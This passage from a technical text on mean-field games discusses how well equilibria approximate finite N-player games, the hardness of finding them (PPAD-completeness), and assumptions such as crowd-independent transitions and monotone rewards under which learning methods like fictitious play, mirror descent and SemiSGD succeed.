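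With a million players, the initial share on one side typically differs from ½ by 0.0005. The difference grows fivefold each round until everyone ends up on the same side in the fifth. With a million times as many players, this takes nine rounds. The equilibrium strategy earns poor rewards when everyone is on one side, so each player loses a fixed amount per round from then on. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, a player can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating, which is the most the total reward allows, up to a constant factor. The proof also suggests that a different strategy, one that stays the same over time, would do well in the finite game over a long horizon.

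Stationary games with a discount factor γ have a similar problem. When γ is above 0.71, a player in some N-player games can still gain an amount of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)) by changing strategy. With γ = 0.99 the exponent is −0.0145, so multiplying the number of players by a million reduces this quantity by only 18%.

### Assumptions that help

The assumptions that make the equilibrium useful for finite games differ from those that let algorithms find it. If transitions do not depend on the crowd, L is at most 1 and small imbalances do not grow, so the equilibrium is useful for finite games. It can still be hard to find, since two of the three hardness results cover such games. If the Lasry–Lions condition also holds, fictitious play and mirror descent can find it.

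| Assumptions | Finding an equilibrium | Possible gain among N players |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth costs and transitions only | PPAD-complete | can require N of order 2^H |
| Transitions independent of the crowd | PPAD-complete | at most of order H³/√N |
| The same, with monotone rewards | exploitability falls like 1/k in continuous-time analysis | at most of order H³/√N |
| Stationary game, regularised, with a contracting population | error shrinks by a constant factor per round | at most of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N, plus the bias |

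Even the favourable bounds can be weak. If the reward per step is at most 1, no player can gain more than H over H time steps. The bound H³/√N is smaller than this only if the number of players N exceeds H⁴, up to a constant factor. For 100 time steps, that is about a hundred million players. The actual gain may be much smaller than the bound.

A general guarantee for learning also needs assumptions beyond smoothness. *All in One* (2026) describes SemiSGD, a method that updates the value function and the population together from each sample instead of fixing one while solving for the other. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, even when the transitions depend on the crowd. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, such a guarantee cannot cover every smooth game, because finding a stable crowd is PPAD-complete in some of them.
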